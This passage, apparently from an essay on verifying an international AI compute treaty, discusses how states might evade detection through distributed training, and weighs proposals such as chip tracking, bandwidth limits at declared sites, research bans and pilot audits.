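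A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Nine such groups could do it together in under three months if the slow links between them caused no delay. The draft would count them as one cluster because they work together, but someone would first have to discover that the sites were connected. Scher and Thiergart regard advances in distributed training as a serious threat, and think a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centers for this reason.

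Their answer is to track chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings, since a chip in a small room is still missing from the register. They also favor limiting the connections at declared sites. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to take part in a large training run. This seems one of the more practical proposals, because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to secret code. It wouldn't stop fine-tuning, however, because 128 H100s could complete the first section's example run in less than two days without using the outside link.

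To slow algorithmic progress, the draft would ban research that makes training much more efficient or easier to distribute. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview and keep track of. But it acknowledges that a small secret effort might involve only a few people with ordinary equipment. A military laboratory would be especially well suited to such an effort, since its staff already work in secret and its government could keep foreign interviewers away. The ban may be necessary for the treaty to last, but compliance with it is much harder to verify than the number of chips.

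Baker and colleagues give a more modest and more convincing reply. In their account, verification would cover the largest and newest systems, so that governments understood them and could prepare defenses before smaller groups could build the same thing. They don't expect it to prevent a given capability forever. Such verification would be worth having for large military training runs, but it offers little to a treaty partner mainly concerned about a rival fine-tuning existing models for its armed forces.

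Experiments could settle part of this argument. A government could hide a cluster on its own territory and see whether a separate team found it, or two allies could audit each other's data centers after one of them had run a secret job. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and deliberate attempts to break the proposed systems. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their treaty, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would include the locations and capacities of their data centers, but the two governments haven't agreed to exchange them.
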